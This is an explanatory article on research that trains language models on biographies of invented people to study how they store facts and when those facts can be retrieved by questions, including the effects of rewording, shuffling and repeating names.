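# Storage and extractability of facts that language models learn from synthetic biographies

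## Background: how the synthetic biography experiments work

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. It learns facts from the large amounts of text it is trained on, so it can often give Abraham Lincoln's birthplace without looking it up. Since 2023, researchers have trained small models on biographies of invented people to study how models store and retrieve such facts.

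The experiments distinguish storage from extractability, and a model can have the first without the second. A model has stored a fact if it reproduces the fact when given the text that surrounded it in training. The fact is extractable if the model can use it to answer a question about the person, even though that question was not in its training data.

### Inside a language model

Models handle text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take several.

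A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, which is called next-token prediction. To write a sentence, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Answering a question works the same way, because an answer is a probable continuation of the question.

A language model computes its predictions using numbers called weights, which start out random. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. No copy of the text remains afterwards, so any fact the model can produce without being shown it must come from the weights.

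Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, such as questions with their answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For example, LoRA might correct a 768 by 768 weight matrix, which holds 589,824 numbers, by adding the product of two trained matrices of 768 by 8 and 8 by 768. These two matrices hold 12,288 numbers in total.

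Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise that vector layer by layer. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. Each hidden state has 768 numbers in the smaller models of the biography experiments. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last position.

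The stack alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors from only that position and earlier ones, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of their textbook. So when a biography opens with a person's name, the hidden state at the name can contain facts about that person only if they come from the model's weights.

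A feed-forward layer applies the same small network to the vector at each position separately. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on factual recall, which treats these layers as something like a database that takes in a vector representing a name and returns facts about the person.

### Why the people are invented

A model trained on the web that correctly answers which city Lincoln was born in may have learned the answer from a biography of Lincoln, or its training data may have contained that very question with its answer. The second explanation is plausible because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, models train on many FAQ lists and tables of factoid questions. The answer is the same in both cases, but the model has carried a fact over from one form of text to another only in the first.

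Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who introduced the biography experiments in *Physics of Language Models*, explain why deleting such questions from the data and training again would not settle the matter. A filter that catches the question about Lincoln's birthplace may still miss a question about where he grew up, or the same question in French or with broken grammar.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages equivalent in substance to problems from two programming tests. They then ran standard filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The percentage would probably be different for short questions about birthplaces, but the weakness is general, because most of these filters look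 for matching strings of characters or words, which a paraphrase changes.

The people in the biographies are invented, so no web page mentions them, and the models start from random weights. The experimenter therefore knows every training sentence about each person, how often it appeared, and whether the training data also included questions about that person.

Using invented people also prevents educated guesses. A model could guess a real person's birthplace from their name, or their likely employers from a degree in geology. In the synthetic biographies, almost every fact is drawn at random, independently of the others, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Zucchet and colleagues call such facts atomic, meaning that none follows from another, and value the design because it separates recall from reasoning.

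This control makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. A model trained only on short biographies has seen very little of the language, and experiments with biographies alone cannot establish whether it handles facts as a large commercial model does.

### The biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li generated profiles of 100,000 fictional people. Each person has a unique full name, drawn from lists of 400 first, 400 middle and 1,000 last English names, and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The researchers did not check the profiles for plausibility. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099, so some people have jobs despite birth dates in the future, and others work for companies founded long after their lifetimes.

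The program that writes the biographies has 46 to 52 sentence templates for each attribute. It picks one template per attribute, fills in the value and joins the six sentences. A biography in this style might read:

> Odette Marlow Finch entered the world on May 14, 1962. She grew up in Tucson, AZ. She took her degree at Oberlin College. She concentrated on Geology. She held a position at FedEx. She did her job in Memphis, TN.

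Six questions go with it, one for each attribute:

| Attribute | Possible values | Templates | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | 46 | What is the birth date of Odette Marlow Finch? | May 14, 1962 |
| Birth city | 200 | 49 | What is the birth city of Odette Marlow Finch? | Tucson, AZ |
| University | 300 | 49 | Which university did Odette Marlow Finch attend? | Oberlin College |
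| Major | 100 | 52 | What major did Odette Marlow Finch study? | Geology |
| Employer | 263 | 47 | Which company did Odette Marlow Finch work for? | FedEx |
| Work city | follows from the employer | 48 | Where did Odette Marlow Finch work? | Memphis, TN |

Work city is the only attribute that is deliberately not drawn independently. It is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so a model could in principle infer it from the employer without connecting it to the person. It is also the easiest attribute to guess. Of the 263 companies, 13.7% have their headquarters in New York, so a model that always answered New York would be right about that often, while a blind guess at a birth city would be right one time in 200.

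In the basic version of the dataset, which Allen-Zhu and Li call "bioS single", each person has one biography with fixed wording and sentence order (the fixed-text condition). The full name appears once, at the beginning, and pronouns replace it afterwards. The birth date always comes first and the work city last. Training repeats each biography hundreds of times (about 540 passes for the smallest model).

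In this condition, the model sees the facts about each person, including Finch, worded in only one way, but the wording varies widely from person to person. The templates allow about 13 billion different wordings of a biography and are chosen separately for each person. Any one template for birth cities appears in the biographies of about 2,000 people, so the model still gets plenty of practice with every phrase.

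Allen-Zhu and Li vary the biographies in three ways, which they call "knowledge augmentation". They write two or five biographies per person with freshly drawn templates, shuffle the order of the sentences, and replace the pronouns with the full name. A second text about Finch might begin with her job at FedEx and end with her birth date. They apply these changes alone and in combination, with different numbers of rewordings and shuffles, which gives 15 variants to compare with the fixed text.

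Allen-Zhu and Li built a second dataset, "bioR", so that their findings would not rest on stiff template prose alone. They gave Llama, a language model from Meta, the six facts about each of the same 100,000 people, asked for a 50-word biography, and repeated the request until all six facts appeared. The results read more like biographies from a company website. The order of the facts varies from person to person, and Llama adds details. It described one woman as a vice president with a husband and three children, although her prompt mentioned a job at Procter & Gamble but no title or family. The basic version again has one biography per person.

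Other groups have had to rebuild the data. Allen-Zhu and Li had not released theirs by April 2024, according to *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), whose own version uses different lists of names and companies. The copies differ in ways that matter when comparing numbers across papers. For instance, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) omits the work city and uses five templates per attribute, compared with about 50 in the original.

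Later papers have scaled up the design and put it to new uses. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a sequel to the 2023 work in the same series, uses template biographies for up to 20 million people, and 40 Llama-written biographies for each of up to one million people. A later instalment, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses the design to compare model architectures, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gives 1,000 invented people biographies that contradict each other.

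### Measuring storage and extractability

Storage and extractability are both measured as accuracies that a program can compute. To measure storage, Allen-Zhu and Li give the model a biography from its training data, cut off just before an attribute. For Finch's birth city, the input would be her name, the sentence about her birth date, and "She grew up in". The model is correct if the token it rates most probable is the first token of "Tucson, AZ". The storage accuracy for each attribute is the share of people for whom the model is correct.

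Extractability is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, measured on people about whom the training data contained no questions. The input is only the question, without the biography, and the model generates a complete answer. A synonym counts as wrong, and so does "Tucson" without the state.

The second test seems stricter because it scores the whole value, while the first scores only one token. Allen-Zhu and Li report that scoring whole values in both tests makes little difference. The tests differ much more in the information they give the model. In the storage test, the model sees the name, the familiar wording and every earlier fact in the text, any of which might trigger the right token. In the second test, it sees a question that gives only the name and the kind of fact wanted, in wording that no biography contains.

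A third measure falls between these two. Zucchet and colleagues hold back some of the templates for each person and later test the model on biographies written with them. A model that succeeds can produce the fact in a sentence it has not seen about that person, so it is doing more than reciting the training text. But the sentence is still a statement in a biography, and the model has seen the same template in other people's biographies, so success does not show that it could answer a question about the fact.

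A model trained only on biographies has never seen a question and may well fail to answer one. The experiments therefore divide the people into two groups. The training data includes all 100,000 biographies, but questions and answers about only half of the people. This gives the model 50,000 examples of how each kind of question relates to a biography. The other half are the held-out people, whose biographies appear in the training data without any questions about them. If the model answers questions about them more accurately than it could by guessing, it must be drawing on their biographies.

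Correct answers about the first group prove much less. The model has seen those answers directly and may simply have memorised them.

The questions can be introduced at two different times. In two-stage training, the model is pretrained on the biographies alone and then fine-tuned on the questions. This resembles the usual industry practice of training a model on web text first and on instructions and answers later. Allen-Zhu and Li try both full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA is a useful check because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, whereas heavy fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier.

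In mixed training, the model trains from the start on biographies of everyone and questions about half of the people. Each 512-token stretch of data contains only biographies or only questions. The people in each stretch are selected at random, so a person's questions are not deliberately placed next to their biography. Questions make up four-fifths of the tokens in most of Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed runs, a far larger share than in ordinary pretraining. As in two-stage training, the model is tested on six questions about each held-out person, with only the person's name provided.

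## Facts stored word for word that questions cannot retrieve

In the fixed-text condition, a model can store nearly every fact and still fail almost every question about people left out of its fine-tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) reports this for a model with 124 million parameters, pretrained on one biography for each of the 100,000 people and then fine-tuned on questions about half of them.

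After pretraining, the model predicted the attributes' first tokens correctly more than 99% of the time when given the preceding text. Full fine-tuning then made its answers about the first 50,000 people nearly perfect. The model had stored the biographies of the 50,000 held-out people just as well, but its average accuracy on the six questions about them was 9.7% with LoRA and slightly lower with full fine-tuning. A larger model trained on the biographies written by Llama did about as badly, at 10.0%.

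### Why the abstract says 0%

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy without varied text as 0%, which is fair for some attributes but wrong for birth dates. Held-out accuracy on birth dates was 33%, or about 16,500 of 50,000 people. Random guessing among the 67,200 possible dates would get fewer than one right, so the model did extract some birth dates.

If the model scores 33% on birth date and averages 9.7% over all six attributes, it averages about 5% on the other five. Even that 5% overstates what the model could retrieve, because always answering "New York" would score 13.7% on work city.

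Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the exception to the birth date's position. It always comes first after the name, so during training the model had to predict "May 14, 1962" from little more than "Odette Marlow Finch", the same name that appears in the question. By the time the model had to predict "Tucson, AZ", the text also contained the birth date, which identifies a person nearly as well as a name does because, with 100,000 people and 67,200 dates, only one or two people share each date. The model could therefore learn to predict the city from the date, which doesn't help when the question contains only the name. The researchers' probes of the hidden states support this explanation.

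Position can't be the whole story, since two-thirds of the birth dates were still wrong.

### Training time, model size, fine-tuning and forgetting

Too little training is unlikely to explain the failure to retrieve these facts. The smallest model trained for 80,000 steps, each on 96 stretches of 512 tokens, or about 3.9 billion tokens in total. The biographies average 73 tokens each and total only 7.3 million, so the model went through the collection about 540 times. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a larger model for 1,350 passes, and it failed in the same way. Accuracy on the attribute tokens was already above 99%, so further passes could do little to improve storage.

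That larger model had 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 per person in the data, so a shortage of parameters is also an unlikely cause. A scaled-down version of the Llama architecture gave similar results. The best evidence on size comes from an experiment that changed only the text. When the researchers gave the small model five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, held-out accuracy reached 96.6%.

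The same comparison is evidence against a poor fine-tuning recipe as the cause, because the same recipe produced both 96.6% and 9.7%. Allen-Zhu and Li also searched for a better recipe. With LoRA, they combined corrections of rank 2 to 32 in the attention layers with corrections of rank 0 to 128 in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The rank sets how many independent directions a correction can change. A high rank in the embedding layer helped somewhat, perhaps because questions look so different from biographies. For full fine-tuning, they tried three learning rates with two strengths of weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) and reported the best result on held-out people. None of these settings came close to solving the problem.

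The model had examples showing what the questions meant, but it could memorize all 300,000 answers without learning to retrieve facts from the biographies.

The remaining possible explanation is that fine-tuning on half the people erased the facts about the others. Full fine-tuning could do this because it can change every weight. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns a separate correction, which can be removed to recover the original model with all its biographies. Yet held-out accuracy was only slightly better with LoRA. The correction could still interfere with recall while it is in place, so this result does not rule out forgetting, but it makes forgetting a poor explanation for a failure this large.

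Other work suggests that forgetting lowers accuracy slightly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages and on questions that the passages answer. On one set of questions, the model got 12.6% exactly right when it trained on passages and questions together, and 10.3% when it trained on the questions after the passages. On another set, the scores were 15.7% and 15.1%. The researchers suspect that the model forgets some of the passages while it trains on the questions.

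### Whether the model had room for the facts

Arithmetic can check the objection about model size. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so recording one of *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits. Finch's birth date takes 16.04 bits, her birth city 7.64, her university 8.23, her major 6.64 and her employer 8.04. Her work city adds none because it follows from the employer. The total is about 46.6 bits per person, or 4.7 million bits for all 100,000 people.

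Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can hold in the 2024 *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes on varied biographies and worked out how much each model must have learned to predict the attributes as well as it did. Leaving names aside, the formula for one person is

bits learned = log₂(*S* / e^*loss*)

where *S* is the number of possible combinations of attributes and *loss* is the model's total prediction error on the attribute tokens, measured with natural logarithms. A model that guesses evenly among all combinations has a loss of ln *S* and scores zero bits. A perfect model has a loss of zero and scores log₂ *S*, which they give as 47.6 bits because they also count one bit for the person's pronoun. The researchers then add the bits needed for the names, sum over all the people and divide by the number of parameters.

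When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* counts the 124-million-parameter model as having only 88 million parameters because most of its vocabulary never appears in the biographies.

The small model in the fixed-text experiment trained for 540 passes, which is between the two training lengths. Even at the lower rate, it could store 88 million bits, almost 19 times what the attributes require. By the same calculation, the 682-million-parameter model could store about 125 times what it needed.

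A model that recites biographies word for word must store more than attributes, though. Picking out 100,000 names from the 160 million possible ones takes about 10.6 bits per name, and choosing among 13 billion possible template wordings takes another 33.6 bits per person. With the attributes and the pronoun, the total is about 92 bits per person, or 9.2 million bits in all, still only about a tenth of the lower estimate for the small model.

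Later estimates of capacity are similar or higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models and gives an overall range of 2 to 4.

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this more directly in their 2024 work by measuring capacity on biographies written once per person and repeated 1,000 times. The peak was again around 2 bits per parameter, slightly lower than with varied text. They attribute the difference to capacity that the model wastes on memorising sentence structures. Unlike in the fixed-text condition, the order of the sentences differed from person to person, but extraction from this kind of text was no better, at 4.4% in the 2023 experiments.

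So two models can have almost the same count of stored bits even when one answers nearly every question and the other nearly none. The two measures mostly agree when the training text is varied. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models trained on such text on questions and found that extractable knowledge largely matched stored knowledge, except in models filled to capacity, where it was lower by a factor of about 1.2.

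The 2025 *Physics of Language Models* also states that capacity depends little on the format of the knowledge, such as word length, vocabulary size or the use of an abstract code instead of English. It bases this on earlier experiments. The paper itself tests Canon layers, small components that mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. Its capacity tests use freshly worded biographies throughout, so that models store facts about a person and do not merely memorise particular phrases. The paper is therefore consistent with the earlier finding about fixed text but does not retest it.

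### Reciting the biography before answering

A model that has memorised Finch's biography could also answer a question about her birth city by writing out the biography, starting from her name, and then copying "Tucson, AZ" from that text. It is well suited to both steps, because it was trained on reciting biographies hundreds of times and its attention layers can pick up a word from any earlier position.

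The storage test doesn't guarantee that this would work, because it gives the model the true text up to each attribute. A model reciting from the name alone also has to produce the right wording. If it began Finch's biography with the wrong template, it would have to continue from a sentence it had never seen about her.

Zhu and colleagues tested recitation with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it to memorise several hundred Wikipedia passages, each labelled with an identifier such as a title or a number. For most passages, the training data also included examples of the task. The researchers tested the model on the rest, much as the biography experiments use held-out people.

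Given only an identifier, the model reproduced 85% of held-out passages exactly when the identifiers were titles, and 95% when they were numbers. It did much worse when it had to produce one particular sentence, or answer a question about the passage, without writing out the rest. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct responses with titles as identifiers.

| Task | Direct response | After reciting the passage | With the passage in the prompt |
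|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce one numbered sentence | 34.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| Answer a question about the passage | 26.7 | 59.7 | 73.7 |

Most of the sentences the model got right without reciting were first sentences. Birth dates in the fixed-text biographies follow the same pattern. In both cases, the information straight after the identifier is the easiest to retrieve directly. Training on several copies of each passage did not help with later sentences, and the score fell to 23.5%. Two newer models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, had similar difficulties and improved similarly with reciting.

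Recitation only helps if the model recites the right text. When Zhu and colleagues gave the model the title of an unrelated passage, reciting lowered its score on questions from 20.7% to 16.0%. In the test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the questions came with no identifier, so the model had to work out which passage was relevant. Reciting first raised the two mixed-training scores only from 12.6% to 16.1% and from 15.7% to 21.0%, and the recitations were often inaccurate. Questions about the invented people are more favourable to recitation because they contain the full name that opens the biography.

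The scores come from a pretrained model and Wikipedia passages, so they don't predict how well a model trained only on biographies would do. But they show that a model can fail to give a fact directly and then give it correctly by using the same memorised text, without being shown the passage. Something similar may happen in much larger models. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering lets models recall facts they otherwise effectively can't, even for simple questions.

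If the model can state Finch's birth city only after reciting her biography, whether the city counts as extractable is debatable. There is a good case that it does, since every word of the recitation came from the model's weights and a user who sees only the final answer has no reason to care how the model got there. The argument against is that the model reads the city from the recited text, as it would if someone had pasted the biography into the prompt, and its weights still do not link the question directly to the city.

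Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different questions. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the model could give the attribute immediately after the question, and found that it mostly could not. Their result does not show what the model could do if it were allowed to write other text before answering.

### Changing the form of the request

Even when a model must answer without writing anything first, the wording of the request can affect the result. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 410 million parameters on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model had already been trained on statements of the same form about other invented countries.

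The model correctly completed the training sentence for 99.5% of the countries tested. It scored 88.5% on "The capital city of X is", a paraphrase it was not trained on in the experiment. When the prompt was formatted as a list entry, "- Capital of X:", it got none right, even after training on the facts for four times as long.

The first model needed experience with other kinds of request. Jang and colleagues gave a second model the same training on the new capitals, but this model had earlier been trained on the other countries' capitals in five forms, including questions and short labels. It answered 97.7% of the list requests, although it had never seen that exact form either. The two models had learned the new facts about equally well by every measure the researchers tried.

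*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives a similar account of larger models, in which they recall facts when a query matches the conditions of training but have more difficulty when it differs from them.

A model can also learn to answer a new form of request after it has memorised the facts, which limits one of Allen-Zhu and Li's broader claims, that a model which has memorised text word for word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge". In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which a little fine-tuning was enough to extract memorised facts. They had a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise invented facts such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where the meaningless symbol [X] stood for the relation "mother". There were 100 facts for each of five relations, and the model went through them 20 times.

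At that point the model answered 36% of ordinary requests for the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 facts per relation, using one ordinary phrasing, and it correctly answered requests for 76% of the held-out facts. Eight models from four families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all improved substantially.

In a test on one relation, Wu and colleagues found that more memorisation helped. They applied the same brief fine-tuning after different amounts of rote learning, and accuracy on new phrasings rose from 35% after three passes through the facts to 98% after 20. After 20 passes of rote learning, fine-tuning on just one fact for eight passes was enough to reach 76%.

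This is compatible with the fixed-text result, because the two experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Wu and colleagues used far fewer facts, and their models already knew a great deal of language. Each fact was also a separate line, with only the symbol between the name and the answer. In that respect, all of their facts resemble the birth date, the one attribute that Allen-Zhu and Li's model could often retrieve. Finch's birth city came after another fact, in a biography that never varied. Wu and colleagues do rule out the general claim that later fine-tuning cannot make a fact retrievable if the model memorised it in one fixed form.

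Whether a fact is extractable therefore depends on the form of the request and on the steps the model may take before it answers. The 9.7% figure applies to a model that was fine-tuned on the same questions about 50,000 other people and must immediately answer a plain question that gives the person's name.

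## What rewording, reordering and repeating the name each change

Held-out accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when Allen-Zhu and Li varied both the wording and the sentence order of the biographies. Either change alone helped much less, and reordering each person's only biography lowered accuracy. Repeating the person's full name also helped a great deal, even when each person had only one biography.

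### The three kinds of variation

Rewording uses new sentence templates but keeps the facts in the same order. If one text about Odette Marlow Finch has "She grew up in Tucson, AZ", another might have "She spent her childhood in Tucson, AZ".

Shuffling keeps the full name at the beginning by putting it in whichever sentence comes first. A shuffled biography might begin, "Odette Marlow Finch held a position at FedEx. She grew up in Tucson, AZ."

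Repeating the name means using the person's full name instead of a pronoun in every sentence, as in "Odette Marlow Finch grew up in Tucson, AZ. Odette Marlow Finch took her degree at Oberlin College." In the biographies written by Llama, the full name also replaces partial names, such as a surname alone.

These changes affect which clues a model can use to predict a fact. In the fixed text, the model can predict "Tucson, AZ" from the birth date or the exact wording, neither of which appears in a question. Rewording makes the exact wording a less reliable clue, but the birth date still always comes before the city. Shuffling makes earlier facts less reliable as clues, because the birth date sometimes comes after the city. Repeating the name puts the clue that the question will contain directly before each fact, while leaving the other clues in place.

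### Rewording and shuffling compared

The table gives average accuracy on the six questions about held-out people for the 124-million-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. It also shows roughly how many times each text appeared during pretraining.

| Biographies | Texts per person | Readings of each text | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1 | 540 | 9.7 |
| One shuffle | 1 | 540 | 4.4 |
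| Five rewordings in fixed order | 5 | 108 | 41 |
| Five shuffles of the same sentences | 5 | 108 | 70 |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 5 | 108 | 96.6 |
| French translation added | not reported | not reported | about 40 |

With five texts per person, shuffling helps much more than rewording, but doing both helps far more than either alone. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found, using their own biographies, that random order was critical and some variety of wording was also necessary.

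Allen-Zhu and Li mention the French result only in a footnote and don't describe the set-up, so the result is hard to compare with the others. Still, it suggests that the extra version of a fact can be in another language. They also report a similar pattern for the biographies written by Llama and for models with the Llama architecture.

### Variety or extra exposure

The researchers kept the length of training the same, so having five biographies per person instead of one doesn't give the model more practice with each fact. If Finch has one biography, the model reads it about 540 times. If she has five, it reads each about 108 times, so it still comes across her birth city about 540 times.

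More exposure to the fixed text doesn't close the gap either, since the larger model still failed after 1,350 passes.

Two comparisons suggest that variety does more than reduce the number of times the model reads each text from 540 to 108. The model read each of the five reworded texts about 108 times whether or not the researchers had shuffled the sentences, yet accuracy was 41% without shuffling and 96.6% with it. And when each person had a single fixed text that repeated the full name, the model could answer more than half of the questions about universities and majors despite reading that text hundreds of times.

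Repeating the name also makes the texts longer. A full name takes at least three tokens and replaces a pronoun in five sentences, which adds at least ten tokens to the usual 73. The model can therefore train on each text fewer times in the same training time, at most about 475, but it still retrieves far more facts.

### Accuracy by attribute

A companion paper by the same researchers, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), lists held-out accuracy for four of the six attributes. The columns follow the order of the facts in the fixed text, which gives the birth date and birth city first.

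| Biographies | University | Major | Employer | Work city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| Fixed text, name repeated | 63.0 | 55.7 | 50.5 | 14.1 |
| One shuffle | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| One shuffle, name repeated | 36.9 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 37.9 |
| Five shuffles | 58.3 | 64.9 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Five shuffles, name repeated | 72.6 | 69.1 | 93.0 | 98.6 |
| Five rewordings | 30.9 | 43.5 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
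| Five rewordings, name repeated | 88.4 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 26.8 |
| Five rewordings, shuffled | 91.3 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 98.7 |
| Five rewordings, shuffled, name repeated | 90.6 | 97.9 | 93.7 | 99.0 |

Rewording the biographies while keeping the facts in the same order mainly helps with facts near the name. Since the average over all six attributes is 41%, the birth date and birth city must average about 74%. Accuracy is much lower for university and major, and only 10.2% for employer. For work city, it is no better than always answering New York. However the biography is worded, the model has already read the same four other facts about Finch by the time it has to predict her employer.

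When the order stayed fixed, increasing the number of differently worded texts per person from two to five raised accuracy for major from 26.1% to 43.5% but lowered it for university from 33.1% to 30.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that more variation gives a larger gain, which holds overall but not for every attribute.

Shuffling helps with facts anywhere in the biography, because any fact can now come soon after the name. But with five shuffles of the same sentences, accuracy on universities is still only 58.3%. Each sentence about Finch keeps its wording in all five texts, so the model may link Oberlin College to her name combined with the phrase "took her degree at", which the question doesn't contain. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models can store facts in short phrases like this. Adding rewording to the shuffles raises accuracy on universities to 91.3%.

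Employer and work city do better than university and major when the sentences are shuffled five times. This may be because employer and work city are strong clues to each other, so learning to predict one from the name also helps predict the other.

### Why a single shuffle hurts

With one shuffle, the sentence order differs from person to person, but each person still has only one biography. Finch's might begin with FedEx and put Tucson after Geology. The same facts then come before Tucson every time the model reads the biography, so it can still predict the city from them, as it does with the fixed text.

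After the shuffle, the birth date no longer always follows the name, and losing this useful regularity seems to account for nearly all of the harm. With the fixed text, the six accuracies add up to about 58 percentage points, 33 of which come from the birth date. After one shuffle they add up to about 26, and the four attributes in the table supply almost 25 of those, leaving about 2 for the birth date and birth city together. Accuracy on birth dates must therefore have fallen from 33% to about 2% or less, which is at least 31 points of the total drop of 32.

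The other attributes don't gain what the birth date loses, and the reason is less obvious. Each attribute now comes first in about a sixth of the biographies. If the model could retrieve a third of the facts in that position, as it did with birth dates, accuracy on each attribute would be about 5.5%. Accuracy on university, major and employer is lower than that.

Fine-tuning may explain the shortfall. In the fixed text, the birth date directly follows the name, so the model can improve on all 50,000 practice questions about birth dates by learning to look up the date from the name. After one shuffle, the date still directly follows the name for only about 8,300 of those questions, and memorising the answers may be easier than learning the lookup. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that the shuffle makes extraction harder.

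Adding a second shuffle of the same sentences raised accuracy from 2.4% to 53.1% for university and from 5.0% to 55.0% for major. The model reads each person's facts in two different orders, and a clue that works in one order often fails in the other. Variation between people doesn't produce this gain, because it leaves the clues in each person's text unchanged.

### What repeating the name adds

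Replacing pronouns with the person's name raises accuracy from 2.3% to 63.0% for university and from 1.1% to 50.5% for employer, even though each person still has only one biography in one order. This suggests that facts do not always need variety to become extractable.

The extra names add no new information, and the model's attention layers can already access the name at the start of the text from any later position. But with the ordinary fixed text, the model could predict the answer from the facts just before it, without using the name. Repetition makes the name appear more often and closer to each fact, which probably makes the connection between them easier to learn.

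Repeating the name has little effect on work city accuracy while the order of the facts is fixed. Accuracy is 14.1% with one text and 26.8% with five rewordings. In the fixed order, the employer always comes just before the work city and determines it completely, so the model can predict "Memphis, TN" from "FedEx" even with Finch's name between them. Shuffling weakens this link by sometimes putting the work city before the employer. One shuffle does this for about half of the people, and five shuffles do it at least once for about 97%. This is why, when the texts repeat the name, a single shuffle raises accuracy on work city from 14.1% to 37.9% while lowering it for university, major and employer.

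Repeating the name matters less once the texts are both reworded and shuffled. With two texts per person, it still raises accuracy from 83.3% to 93.7% for employer and from 83.5% to 97.8% for work city, but with five it makes almost no difference.

Varied text doesn't make facts extractable in every kind of model. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a model based on BERT, an older language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained it for almost twice as many steps as the ordinary model and gave it the number of tokens in each answer. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, however varied the biographies were.

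The researchers again attribute this to competing clues, this time within the answer. When the model has to fill in a hidden "Tucson", the "AZ" after it narrows down the city, so the model needs the person's name less. The day, month and year of a birth date don't help predict one another, and many majors are single words, so the name is the best clue for those attributes.

### Varied text about other people

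In all of these comparisons, everyone in a training set had the same kind of text. Allen-Zhu and Li also pretrained a model on a mix of two groups. The "minority" group was the original 100,000 people, with one shuffled biography each. The "celebrity" group was another 100,000 people with different names, who had five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on the minority.

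Accuracy on the minority was 86.8% when pretraining included the celebrities and 4.4% when it did not, with the same minority biographies in both cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with texts written by Llama, using one for each person in the minority and five for each celebrity. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on the minority from 10.0% to 76.3%, and it reached 82.2% when the texts about both groups repeated the full name.

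The celebrities' biographies must have changed what the model learned in pretraining, because the questions used in fine-tuning did not cause the effect. In another version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the minority and tested it on the other half, as in the original experiments, and found negligible differences.

Greater exposure to the minority's biographies can't be the cause either, unless the researchers trained the model for much longer. In the combined data, five of every six biographies are about celebrities. (The paper gives the celebrities' share as one-sixth, but that must be the minority's share if each celebrity has five texts.) If training lasted the usual 80,000 steps, the model processed each minority biography only about 90 times, compared with 540 times when there were no celebrities.

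Training on more ordinary English doesn't produce the effect. In one test with the Llama-written texts, the researchers replaced the celebrities' biographies with Wikipedia and book text from a 16-gigabyte collection. The replacement made up half of the training text. The model's general English improved, but it still had trouble retrieving facts about the minority.

Celebrity biographies help less when their format differs from the minority's. In one test, the minority's biographies had a fixed sentence order while the celebrities' were shuffled. In the other, the minority's biographies repeated the full name and the celebrities' did not. Accuracy on the minority improved substantially in both tests, but less than when the two groups' biographies differed only in the number of versions.

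### A property of the fact or of the model

The celebrity experiment shows that a fact can become extractable without the model training on several versions of it. The model trained on only one version of each minority biography, and whether it could retrieve the facts depended mostly on the rest of the training data.

A more plausible account is that the model learns a general way of storing facts. The words and facts before an answer vary in the celebrities' biographies, so the name is the most dependable clue, and the model learns to retrieve facts from names. It can then store facts about other people in the same way, even if their own biographies would not have required this. In the researchers' probes of the hidden states, the minority's attributes are more closely tied to the names when the training data includes the celebrities, which supports this account.

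A model can learn to retrieve some attributes from a person's name but not others. With five rewordings in a fixed order, the same model could give most birth dates and birth cities but only about one in ten employers. The weaker results with mismatched formats also suggest that when a model learns a way of storing facts from one kind of text, it can only partly apply it to another.

A person's own biographies still matter somewhat. The minority's 86.8% is about ten points below the 96.6% reached when everyone had five varied texts. The two models also differed in how many people they had to learn about and how often they were trained on each text, so variety alone may not explain the gap.

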